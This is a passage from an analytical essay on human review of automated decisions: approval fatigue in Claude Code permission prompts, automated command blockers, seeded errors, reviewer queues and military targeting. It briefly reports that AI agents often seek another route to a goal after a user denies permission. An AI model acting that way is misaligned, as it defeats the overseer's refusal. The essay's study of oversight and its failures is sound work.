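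The objection is strong, but it applies mainly to holds on individual predictions, because Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. Holds on a new form, a matching programme or a model are closer to his own proposal, which also depends on people, who can fail in the same ways. Australia's Cabinet, for example, approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't mention averaging. Publishing that document might have helped, but only if it had described the method honestly.

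Other researchers accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) attributes weak oversight partly to badly designed screens and jobs, which designers can improve. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, thinks different kinds of software can do much of the checking, and would leave people to decide what a system should do, answer for it and stop it in an emergency. Green himself calls it an open question how far better design could improve human review, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the remedies work.

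### What reviewers catch

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, which was replacing human review in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a second piece of software would approve or block commands instead, and gave the evidence for the change.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. The company also gave the same commands to its blocking software.

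| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89%. The testers did worse on the 116 commands that the software missed, where a human check was most needed. They caught six of these, about 5%, so using both would have caught 943 in total.

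There are good reasons not to generalize from the 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the software would have blocked in the same sessions, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another test, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

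Still, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues also missed many of an agent's unsafe requests, even though judging requests was their only task. The coding testers were trying to get something else done when they saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is much closer to how most people encounter a hold.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer the same kind of prompt many times stop paying close attention to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In the 2026 experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop might reflect which testers got that far, since those who click through everything reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

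Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if only one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users' attempts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience.

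A long record of approvals could mean that people have learned when to trust the agent, or that they have become tired of the prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Such a record therefore doesn't prove that a user is happy for the agent to do what they approved.

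*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain what would happen (some reports involved both). One such prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

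Asking people less often, and about bigger decisions, may help. Wang and colleagues describe products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see. Users may reject many of these plans because they want a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger, but they do seem to be reading them. A benefits office could similarly ask an official one substantive question, such as which income figure describes the household now, instead of asking for six confirmations.

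### When the advice is wrong

Reviewers with professional training also follow bad advice. In the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

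| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the result depends on the error rate they chose and not on how good AI was in 2023. A reviewer who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is more likely to become suspicious than one who sees one in 500, so real reviewers might do worse.

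A randomised trial in real clinics gave a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The doctors don't appear to have copied the chatbot's conclusions, but the result would be the same if they had ignored it, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

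Wrong advice seems to do the most damage when it is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as checking its answer gets harder. This is a good reason to show the payslip beside the claim, because an official who has to telephone another agency for it will often accept the figure on the screen.

Reviewers also risk rejecting good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Today's models are far better than the one tested. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*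 notes that a later trial found a modest benefit, and that doctors may gain more if they are also trained to use AI.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found the same pattern more widely in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. So as models improve, a reviewer with the same information as the model will have less to add. An official can still contribute by finding out something the model doesn't know, such as that the mother lost a job.

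### When officials overrule the software

American judges defer to risk scores far less than radiologists deferred to those suggestions. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which puts more people in jail. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial gaps in detention.

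A racial gap in overrides isn't proof of prejudice in any one case, because two people with the same score can differ in ways that matter. But it is hard to see why those differences would so regularly count against Black defendants. An agency that relies on human discretion to correct a biased algorithm may be adding a second bias.

Reviewers also differ widely from the average. In the bail research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. This suggests that who can release a held case may matter as much as how the hold works. An agency could use its records to identify the officials who override well and find out what they look at.

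In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls about possible child neglect or abuse, and staff decide which families to investigate. When a fault once caused the tool to show some wrong scores, staff were able to override many of them, according to research that Green cites as an exception to his general finding. The staff had the details of each call to compare with the score.

### Accuracy and other aims

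Most of these studies test whether people's overrides make predictions more accurate. That is the right test for reading a mammogram, but many government decisions require more than an accurate prediction.

Suppose a father earned €1,810 last month because he worked an extra shift to pay for a funeral. The limit for the child supplement is €1,800, so the software refuses his claim based on accurate data. An official who can apply a hardship clause might approve it anyway. A study that scored officials against the income rule would count this approval as an error, even though the clause is meant for such cases.

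For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months with a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. They treat discretion as professional expertise and rules of thumb, but also as value judgements, because caseworkers have to weigh people's competing interests. They criticise risk scores for focusing on a family's problems and ignoring its strengths. A caseworker who gives weight to a helpful grandmother may be aiming for a good life for the child, which the score doesn't measure, and not necessarily for a better prediction of risk.

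The right to be heard is a separate matter, and it is met if the mother explains her situation to someone with the power to change the decision, even if the answer is still no. Improving the model can't provide this, and a hold provides it only if the official contacts her. Many holds never involve speaking to the person concerned.

However, a merciful override isn't necessarily a good one. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people who set a policy and the people who review individual cases may want different things. Suppose an employment office introduces an algorithm partly to give more training places to women returning to work, but its advisers prefer to send whoever is most likely to find a job. Each override could seem reasonable, yet together they could undo the policy. In an experiment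 on a standard dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that reviewers could significantly change the overall results even when allowed to alter only a limited share of the recommendations.

Scores can also lead people to give less weight to aims that the scores omit. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk in simulated cases after seeing a risk score, apparently without noticing. An agency that wants its officials to consider hardship should probably show a question about hardship alongside the score.

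### What discretion added in college advising

In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues tried to measure whether people were using information that an algorithm lacked. They studied Georgia State University, where a randomised trial had given 520 new students intensive advising supported by an early-warning system and 517 others ordinary advising. After four years, the first group had higher grades and about six more course credits on average, and after six years more of them had graduated. Of the 11 institutions in the trial, only Georgia State had significant benefits.

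The advisers often knew things that weren't in the university's records. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser built a timetable around classrooms that were close together. For the researchers, advice like this is "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

1. It improves the student's results.
2. The adviser gave it because of something the algorithm couldn't see.
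3. It works better for this student because of that fact.

The test pairs students whose official records are almost identical. Say Ana and Ben have the same school grades and family income, but the adviser helped only Ana plan her degree. Software randomly swaps the advice within many such pairs and checks whether the real pattern of advice matches the students' later results better than the swapped patterns do. If it does, either the advisers knew something that wasn't in the records or their advice changed the results.

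Five of the 20 kinds of advice passed the test for either grades or staying enrolled. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice, so the researchers say 67% was plausibly expert. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it counts all advice of the kinds that passed, including any that was useless.

Three of the five kinds of advice were associated with worse student results. The advisers may have been helping students whose troubles didn't show in the records, or their advice may have done harm. Another kind, recommending a timetable, was associated with staying enrolled, perhaps because students who plan to leave don't ask for one. Schechtman and colleagues prove mathematically that data on records, advice and results alone can't settle such questions. So they also read the advisers' notes and found that the advisers used facts about students' money, health and career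 plans.

The trial can't isolate the effect of discretion, since both groups had human advisers. But it shows what a good reviewer's job might look like. The advisers held more than 5,000 meetings with students, whereas an official who reviews claims from a queue may never speak to a claimant.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The share of decisions that staff override doesn't show whether they override the right ones, though agencies often cite it as evidence that review works.

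Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and three offices review all of them.

| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Office A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Office B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Offices A and B both override 10% of decisions, which matches the system's error rate. Office A removes more than half of the errors, but Office B chooses claims no better than at random and nearly doubles the number of errors. Office C overrides only 2% and seems to approve decisions without checking them, but it does more good than Office B. A manager who set a 10% target would push Office C's staff to overturn correct decisions.

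The system's error rate limits how many overrides can be corrections. If the system were wrong on only 10 of the 1,000 claims, an office with 100 overrides would have overridden at least 90 correct decisions. To use this check, the agency needs an independent estimate of the error rate, such as one from the random sample that officials decide without seeing the system's answer. It should also count hardship overrides separately, because they aren't corrections and would otherwise look like mistakes.

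The overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. If officials overturn 30 of 100 refusals for one group and 10 of 100 for another, the combined rate is 20%, and someone who sees only that figure won't know to ask about the difference.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking officials to record a view before they see the system's answer is probably the best-supported remedy. Green is sceptical of most other remedies but calls this one promising, citing experiments in which it improved people's decisions. Ghanem points out that reviewers who have already read the system's answer are more likely to repeat its mistakes.

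In research, it also matters whether people review a choice before or after they see its effect on the results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a system for AI-assisted social science in which people approve each choice before seeing that effect, much as in blind analysis. The study didn't measure how long reviewers spent on each decision or whether different reviewers would have made the same choices.

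Requiring officials to form a view before they see the machine's answer saves little work, because they have to do the whole job themselves. It suits refusals and other serious decisions better than routine ones. The software should also lock the official's first answer, because otherwise some officials will enter anything to reveal the machine's answer and then copy it.

### Making people stop and think

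An easier method is to add a small obstacle. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that showed a language model's answer. Some participants had to click a second button to confirm that they wanted to see the answer in subjects where a short quiz suggested they were better than the model. The second button also showed their score alongside the model's.

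People who faced the extra click looked at the model's answers significantly less often, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also asked for the model's help less in biology, where nobody had to click twice, perhaps because the reminders had lowered their opinion of the model in general.

The obstacle therefore changed how much people relied on the software without making their answers noticeably better. An agency that counted only how often officials opened the recommendation would have called the obstacle a success. The effect may also fade. La Rosa and Beretta warn in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that people get frustrated by too many obstacles, and also get used to them. They list alternatives, such as showing similar past cases or having software argue for opposite answers, but offer no new data on which works best. For the mother's claim, I expect a question about the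 date of her income to help more than "Are you sure?".

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an agency places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The dangerous command in the coding experiment was another example. Unlike an override rate, seeded errors directly measure what reviewers notice.

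Seeding errors works only if they resemble the system's own. Suppose half of an agency's claims are easy and half are hard, and both the model and the official struggle with the hard ones.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of errors the official misses | 10% | 70% | |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 63 | 64 |

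If the agency spreads its seeded errors evenly over both kinds of claim, the official will miss 40% of them. It might then expect 40 of the model's 100 errors to get through, but 64 do, because most of the model's errors are in the hard claims. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ratio = share missed of the model's own errors ÷ share missed of independently seeded errors

The ratio here is 64% ÷ 40%, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the official's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, and anything higher means that the two tend to fail on the same cases. To calculate the ratio, the agency also has to find the model's real errors, for example by having a second official recheck a random sample from scratch.

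Seeded cases must never lead to a real payment or letter, so the software has to remove them after the official answers. The agency should include correct cases in the test too, or an official could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are false. The agency would do well to use the results mainly to fix the screen and the workload, because if officials lose pay for each miss, they may start to hold every doubtful claim, and families would wait longer.

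Ghanem's article presents an argument and a proposed method, but no experiment. Seeded errors clearly can reveal weak review. The coding experiment can't show whether regular testing also keeps people alert, because each tester saw only one seeded error.

### Authority to refuse

An official who notices a mistake also has to be willing to act on it. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists these rules among the ideas researchers should test. The rules could stop careless or biased overrides, but they could also lead staff to believe that agreeing with the system is safer, as happened in Poland's employment offices.

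A better rule might protect any official who records an honest reason, whichever way they decide. The Allegheny staff who corrected wrong scores worked in an agency that gave supervisors full discretion over which calls to investigate. That is encouraging, but we can't tell how much the discretion mattered without comparing a similar agency that lacked it.

An official who refuses an action also needs a way to forbid its purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that AI agents usually look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies permission. If an official refuses to let an agent email the mother's employer, for example, the agent might try the employer's online form.

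### Practice without the machine

People who rarely do a task tend to get worse at it, and a reviewer who has lost the skill can't check the machine's work. Doctors interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* mostly didn't fear losing their independence, but loss of skill was among the risks that came up. The paper treats it as a long-term danger, and long-term dangers are easy for an organisation to ignore.

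Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI for some examinations, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. If the drop reflects lost skill, the loss appeared within months.

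The obvious remedy is to have people do some cases entirely by themselves. There is little evidence on how many cases they would need. A benefits agency could start with the 200 claims a month that its gateway already holds at random for officials to decide independently. If it shared these among all its reviewers instead of giving them to one specialist team, each would keep some practice in working out a family's income from the documents.

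## What a hold costs in time

A hold delays a decision by the time a claim waits for a reviewer plus the time the review takes. The review takes longer if officials must judge the claim before they see the machine's answer than if they are asked to confirm that answer, and other families wait in the meantime. An agency can easily time a review, but the wait for a reviewer depends on how busy the reviewers are and can grow very quickly.

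### How a small increase makes a long queue

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions an hour and refers 2% of them, or 20, to three reviewers. A review takes six minutes on average, so each reviewer can finish 10 an hour, and the three together can finish 30. Their utilisation, the share of their time spent on reviews, is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%.

Claims still have to wait sometimes, because they arrive unevenly. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the average wait for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. For three reviewers, his method goes as follows:

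1. Divide the arrivals by what one reviewer can finish: a = 20 ÷ 10 = 2. On average, two reviewers are busy.
2. Calculate b = (a³ ÷ 6) ÷ (1 − a ÷ 3). Here b is 4.
3. The chance that a new claim finds all three reviewers busy is b ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2 + b). This is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%.
4. Divide that chance by the spare capacity, which is 30 − 20 = 10 claims an hour. The result is 0.044 hours, or about 2.7 minutes.

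Now suppose the software refers 2.8% of claims. Spare capacity falls from 10 claims an hour to two, and the chance that all the reviewers are busy when a claim arrives rises to 88%. The average wait is 0.88 ÷ 2 = 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes. A 40% increase in referred claims has made the average wait about ten times as long.

| Referral rate | Utilisation | Average wait | Claims waiting or under review |
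|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 67% | 2.7 minutes | 3 |
| 2.4% | 80% | 6.5 minutes | 5 |
| 2.8% | 93% | 26 minutes | 15 |
| 2.9% | 97% | 56 minutes | 30 |
| 3.0% | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The last column comes from Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

average number of claims in the system = arrivals per hour × average hours each claim spends there

Little's law holds for almost any steady queue, whatever the pattern of arrivals, so an agency can calculate the average hold time without timing individual claims. If it usually has 56 held claims and 28 arrive each hour, the average claim is held for two hours (56 ÷ 28).

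Longer reviews have the same effect as more referrals. If officials start phoning claimants and the average review rises from 6 minutes to 8.4, the wait at a 2% referral rate rises from 2.7 minutes to about 37. At a 2.8% referral rate with six-minute reviews, adding a fourth reviewer cuts the wait from 26 minutes to about two, which is probably a bigger improvement than most managers would expect.

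Busy reviewers also take longer to clear a backlog. If a corrupted batch of data causes 100 extra holds, the three reviewers need about 10 hours to clear them at a 2% referral rate, but about 50 hours at 2.8%.

The model assumes that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any claim, and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the wait would be roughly half as long. If the software ran overnight and delivered a day's 160 held claims at once, the average wait would be about 2.6 hours, even with the reviewers busy for only two-thirds of the day. At high utilisation, a queue takes a long time to build up to its average length, so an office that starts each morning with an empty queue would have an average wait of less than 26 minutes.

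The least realistic assumption is that reviewers work the same way however long the queue gets. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An agency that tracks only the length of its queue could mistake rushed reviews for efficiency.

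### When a hold is worth the delay

Chow's rule compares the cost of a review with the cost of an error, but leaves out delay and reviewers' own mistakes. A fuller rule is to hold a decision when:

expected loss prevented − expected harm from wrong overrides > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose an agency's software is wrong 5% of the time. An official who reviews its decisions corrects 60% of the software's errors, wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions, and costs €5 per review. The agency is considering holds on two kinds of decision. One sets the amount of a family's monthly payment. A mistake there does about €60 of harm, because the agency can correct it the next month. The other ends a family's housing payments. If the payments are ended by mistake, the family may lose its home, a harm the agency values at €10,000. Wrongly continuing the payments costs €200.

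| | Setting a monthly amount | Ending housing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | 5% × 60% × €60 = €1.80 | 5% × 60% × €10,000 = €300 |
| Harm from wrong overrides | 95% × 2% × €60 = €1.14 | 95% × 2% × €200 = €3.80 |
| Net benefit | €0.66 | €296.20 |
| Review and delay | €5 + €1 = €6 | €5 + €10 = €15 |
| Hold it? | No | Yes |

For the monthly amount, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only €3 of harm, so better training can't make the hold worthwhile. For the housing payments, the hold pays for itself if the official catches just 4% of the errors. The €10,000 figure is a guess, but the answer would be the same at €1,000.

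The cost of delay should include the delay to everyone else in the queue. In the three-reviewer example, one more claim an hour adds about 16 minutes of total waiting when the referral rate is 2%, and about 15 hours when it is 2.8%. If an hour of waiting costs a family €1, the extra claim at the higher rate costs €15, most of it borne by other families. An agency that counts only the claim's own 26 minutes will hold too many claims.

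### When waiting does the harm

Some people would object that this rule still makes holds look too good, because agencies notice wrong decisions much more readily than slow ones. An official who releases a bad payment may have to explain it to an auditor, but nobody investigates an official who lets a good payment sit for three weeks. If 5% of held decisions are wrong, 95% of the families are waiting for a decision that was already right, and some may be borrowing money for food.

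In medicine, waiting for approval can do more harm than the mistake it is meant to prevent. American health insurers often make doctors get approval before a treatment, a practice called prior authorisation. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of doctors said it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The association campaigns against the practice and the figure rests on doctors' own judgement, but delaying treatment very likely harms some patients.

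This is a good argument against holding payments and treatments. It is much weaker against holding decisions that take something away, because a family whose benefits the agency wants to stop can keep receiving them during the review. Refusals of new claims fall in between. The family gets no money whether its claim is held or refused, but it can't appeal until it has a decision, so holding a refusal that the reviewer then upholds delays the appeal.

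### Capping the load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If AI agents produce more requests than that, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers.

They also suggest a way to check whether the limit is right. Reviewers first judge a set of past cases with plenty of time, and the agency then sees what reviewers catch at the normal pace. If they find 80 of 100 errors with enough time and 45 at the normal pace, they are missing 35 errors because of the workload.

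Naito's cap limits the total hours of review, for example to 100 hours a week. Unfinished work carries over to the next week, so reviewers never have to rush. But if 120 hours of work arrive every week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week, and by Little's law the delay grows with it. The cap makes the shortage of review time visible, and someone then has to decide what to do about it.

Naito focuses mainly on places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit a document and AI has made documents easy to write. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Hiring can't match that sort of growth for long. If the workload rises 30% a year, twice as many reviewers can keep up for only 2.6 years. Robodebt went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week, which would have required about fifty times as many officers.

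Naito proposes limiting submissions by scoring them on things software can count, such as pages and claims, and requiring people to give up some of their own time for anything beyond an ordinary load. They might have to wait two hours or more at an office that checks their identity. In a simulation, the scheme delayed the point of overload by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity, but the inputs were assumed rather than measured. Naito offers the waiting office only as proof that such a scheme is possible and doesn't recommend it, partly because it would burden disabled people and those in remote areas.

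A benefits agency has an easier option, because it chooses its own triggers. To keep utilisation below 80%, it can set the triggers to refer no more than 2.4% of decisions. It should then drop the holds that do the least good, rather than whichever fire last. Naito argues that a right to submit doesn't include a right to immediate processing. That seems fair for a patent application, but less fair for a benefits claim from a family with no other income.

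### Choosing which case comes first

If officials can't review everything, they should start with the cases most likely to be wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested this on datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. In one dataset, 42.5% of the 275 translations they checked were wrong. A language model judged each translation, and people reviewed the suspicious ones. The dataset reached 90% accuracy after people reviewed fewer than 20% of the entries. Without the model's guidance, they would have had to review more than 76%.

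Better ordering can explain only part of that saving. The dataset began 57.5% correct, so fixing 20% of its entries by hand could raise it to 77.5% at most. The language model also proposed corrections, and some must have been applied without a person checking them. An agency that only reorders its queue should expect a smaller saving.

When every claim has to wait for review and reviewers start with those most likely to contain errors, the claims most likely to be correct are reviewed last. An agency can avoid this by releasing the claims at the bottom of the list without review, or by setting a maximum wait after which a claim moves to the front.

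When officials will eventually review every claim, a different order does less harm. They should divide each claim's hourly cost of waiting by the length of its review, and start with the claim that has the highest result. Suppose one claim costs its family €6 for each hour of delay and takes 12 minutes to review, while another costs €2 an hour and takes two minutes. The second should go first, even though each hour of delay costs less. The first family then loses 20 cents by waiting two minutes, whereas the second would lose 40 cents by waiting 12 minutes in the other order.

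Batching saves time when several claims raise the same question. Say a factory closes and ten former workers apply. If an official needs four minutes to look up the closure and two minutes to judge each claim, reviewing them together takes 24 minutes instead of 60. But if the claims arrive 48 minutes apart and the official waits for all ten, the average claim waits 3.6 hours for the batch to fill. A mistake about the closure also affects all ten workers. Batching the claims already in the queue is probably better than waiting for more.

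### Releasing first and checking afterwards

Astronomers sometimes can't wait for a reviewer. The LIGO and Virgo observatories detect gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. The light from a collision can fade quickly, so astronomers need to point other telescopes at it soon. In 2017 people checked each signal before alerting other astronomers, and the first notice about one neutron-star collision took roughly half an hour. Since 2019 software has sent preliminary alerts automatically, usually within minutes, and people then confirm or retract them.

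In the 2019–2020 observing run, the scientists retracted 24 of 80 alerts. A false alert mostly wastes some telescope time, but a late one can mean losing the observation for good, so a 30% error rate is tolerable here, though it would be terrible for benefit decisions.

Provisional release with recall works only if the recall reaches everyone who received the original and they can still undo what they did. Astronomers subscribe to the same alerts and expect retractions. When a benefits agency sends a provisional income figure to a housing agency, the figure has to stay labelled as provisional, and the housing agency has to avoid evicting anyone because of it.

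Provisional payments are easier. Suppose the agency holds 100 claims for a supplement of €150 a month, and 80 turn out to be valid. If the reviews take a month, holding the money leaves the 80 entitled families short by a total of €12,000. Paying everyone during the reviews puts €3,000 at risk, an average of €30 per claim. The agency could promise not to reclaim that month's money from families who answered honestly. Without that promise, some poor families would end up in debt, and cautious families might refuse the payment.

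Reid and colleagues want reviewers of AI agents to be able to roll back actions the agents have staged but not finalised. This makes it much safer to review actions afterwards, but the review needs to happen before anyone outside the organisation acts on the result.

### Short automatic delays

Stock exchanges use pauses that are too short for anyone to investigate properly. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Under today's US rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

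The 15-minute halts give traders time to find out what is happening and put in new orders. They aren't hold points, because trading resumes without anyone having to decide that prices are sensible. Reviewing each trade would be unworkable when computers make thousands a second, but briefly stopping all trading causes less delay.

Such pauses can also cause the panic they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Traders who expected a closure had a reason to sell before it happened. Similarly, applicants could start splitting their claims if they learned that an agency always holds those above a certain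 amount.

An instant transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse because the fraudster usually moves the money on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or the police. They must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

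Suppose a bank holds 100 payments of £2,000, and 10 are scams. If phone calls stop six of the scams, the bank saves its customers £12,000. The 90 customers making genuine payments lose perhaps £20 each in inconvenience, or £1,800 in total, so the holds are worthwhile. But a customer who misses the deadline for buying a house could lose more than all the others combined. The bank should therefore ask about urgency early, even though fraudsters will coach their victims to say the payment is urgent.

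### When nobody responds in time

A timeout default matters most when reviewers are overloaded. In the three-reviewer example, only 0.3% of held claims wait more than half an hour at a 2% referral rate. At 2.8%, about 32% do. An agency might test a half-hour limit in a quiet month and conclude that the default hardly matters, then find that it settles a large share of claims in a busy one. (The real share would be somewhat lower, because each claim that times out shortens the queue.)

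| Default | What happens to the claim | Main danger | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The software's decision takes effect | Unchecked errors, mostly when the system is under strain | Small, reversible decisions |
| Refuse | The proposed action doesn't happen | Valid payments and treatments stop | Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records |
| Escalate | Someone more senior gets the claim | A second queue | Serious decisions that can't wait long |

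Defaulting to "proceed" when nobody reviews a hold in time is riskier than it looks, because a fault in the data often produces many holds at once. The queue is then at its longest, so the software releases the most unchecked decisions when they most need checking.

"Refuse" is ambiguous. Refusing the software's proposal to stop a family's payments means the family keeps getting paid, but refusing a proposal to start payments means the family gets nothing. A rule such as "keep the current situation until someone decides" is clearer, but it still hurts new applicants.

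Escalation needs enough senior staff. In the busy case above, about nine claims an hour would reach the supervisor. If the supervisor also takes six minutes for each, that fills 90% of the working day, not counting other duties. An escalated claim also needs its own default in case the supervisor doesn't respond either.

### Targets in the Iran war

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. In the 2026 war with Iran, it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

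One strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), O'Connor says that media reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Pentagon investigators found that stale satellite images also contributed, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but the Pentagon had not released their findings by 26 November. In *Minab School Strike*, Shrivastav summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also pointed to rushed targeting and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

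Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, makes much the same criticism in an article on MyJoyOnline.

The head of Palantir's UK business says militaries decide how to use the tool, according to MyJoyOnline. Semafor's sources also blame people, and former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do. This defence may well be correct, but the complaint about speed stands, because software can work exactly as designed and still give its reviewers more targets than they can check.

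A strike rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so spending one more analyst-hour on each would take about 42 analysts at any moment, or about 125 people in three shifts. Finding that many qualified people would take planning, but it doesn't seem impossible for the US military. The strike rate alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets, since planners may have approved many of them before the war.

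More time alone might not have saved the school. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed a school on the site. But reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target, and could have studied the file for an hour and still approved it. A hold on any target with old imagery would have addressed this more directly, by requiring someone to compare the file with a recent picture. The delay would usually matter little for a building, which will still be there the next day. A mobile missile launcher may be gone by then, so the case for a quick decision is much stronger.

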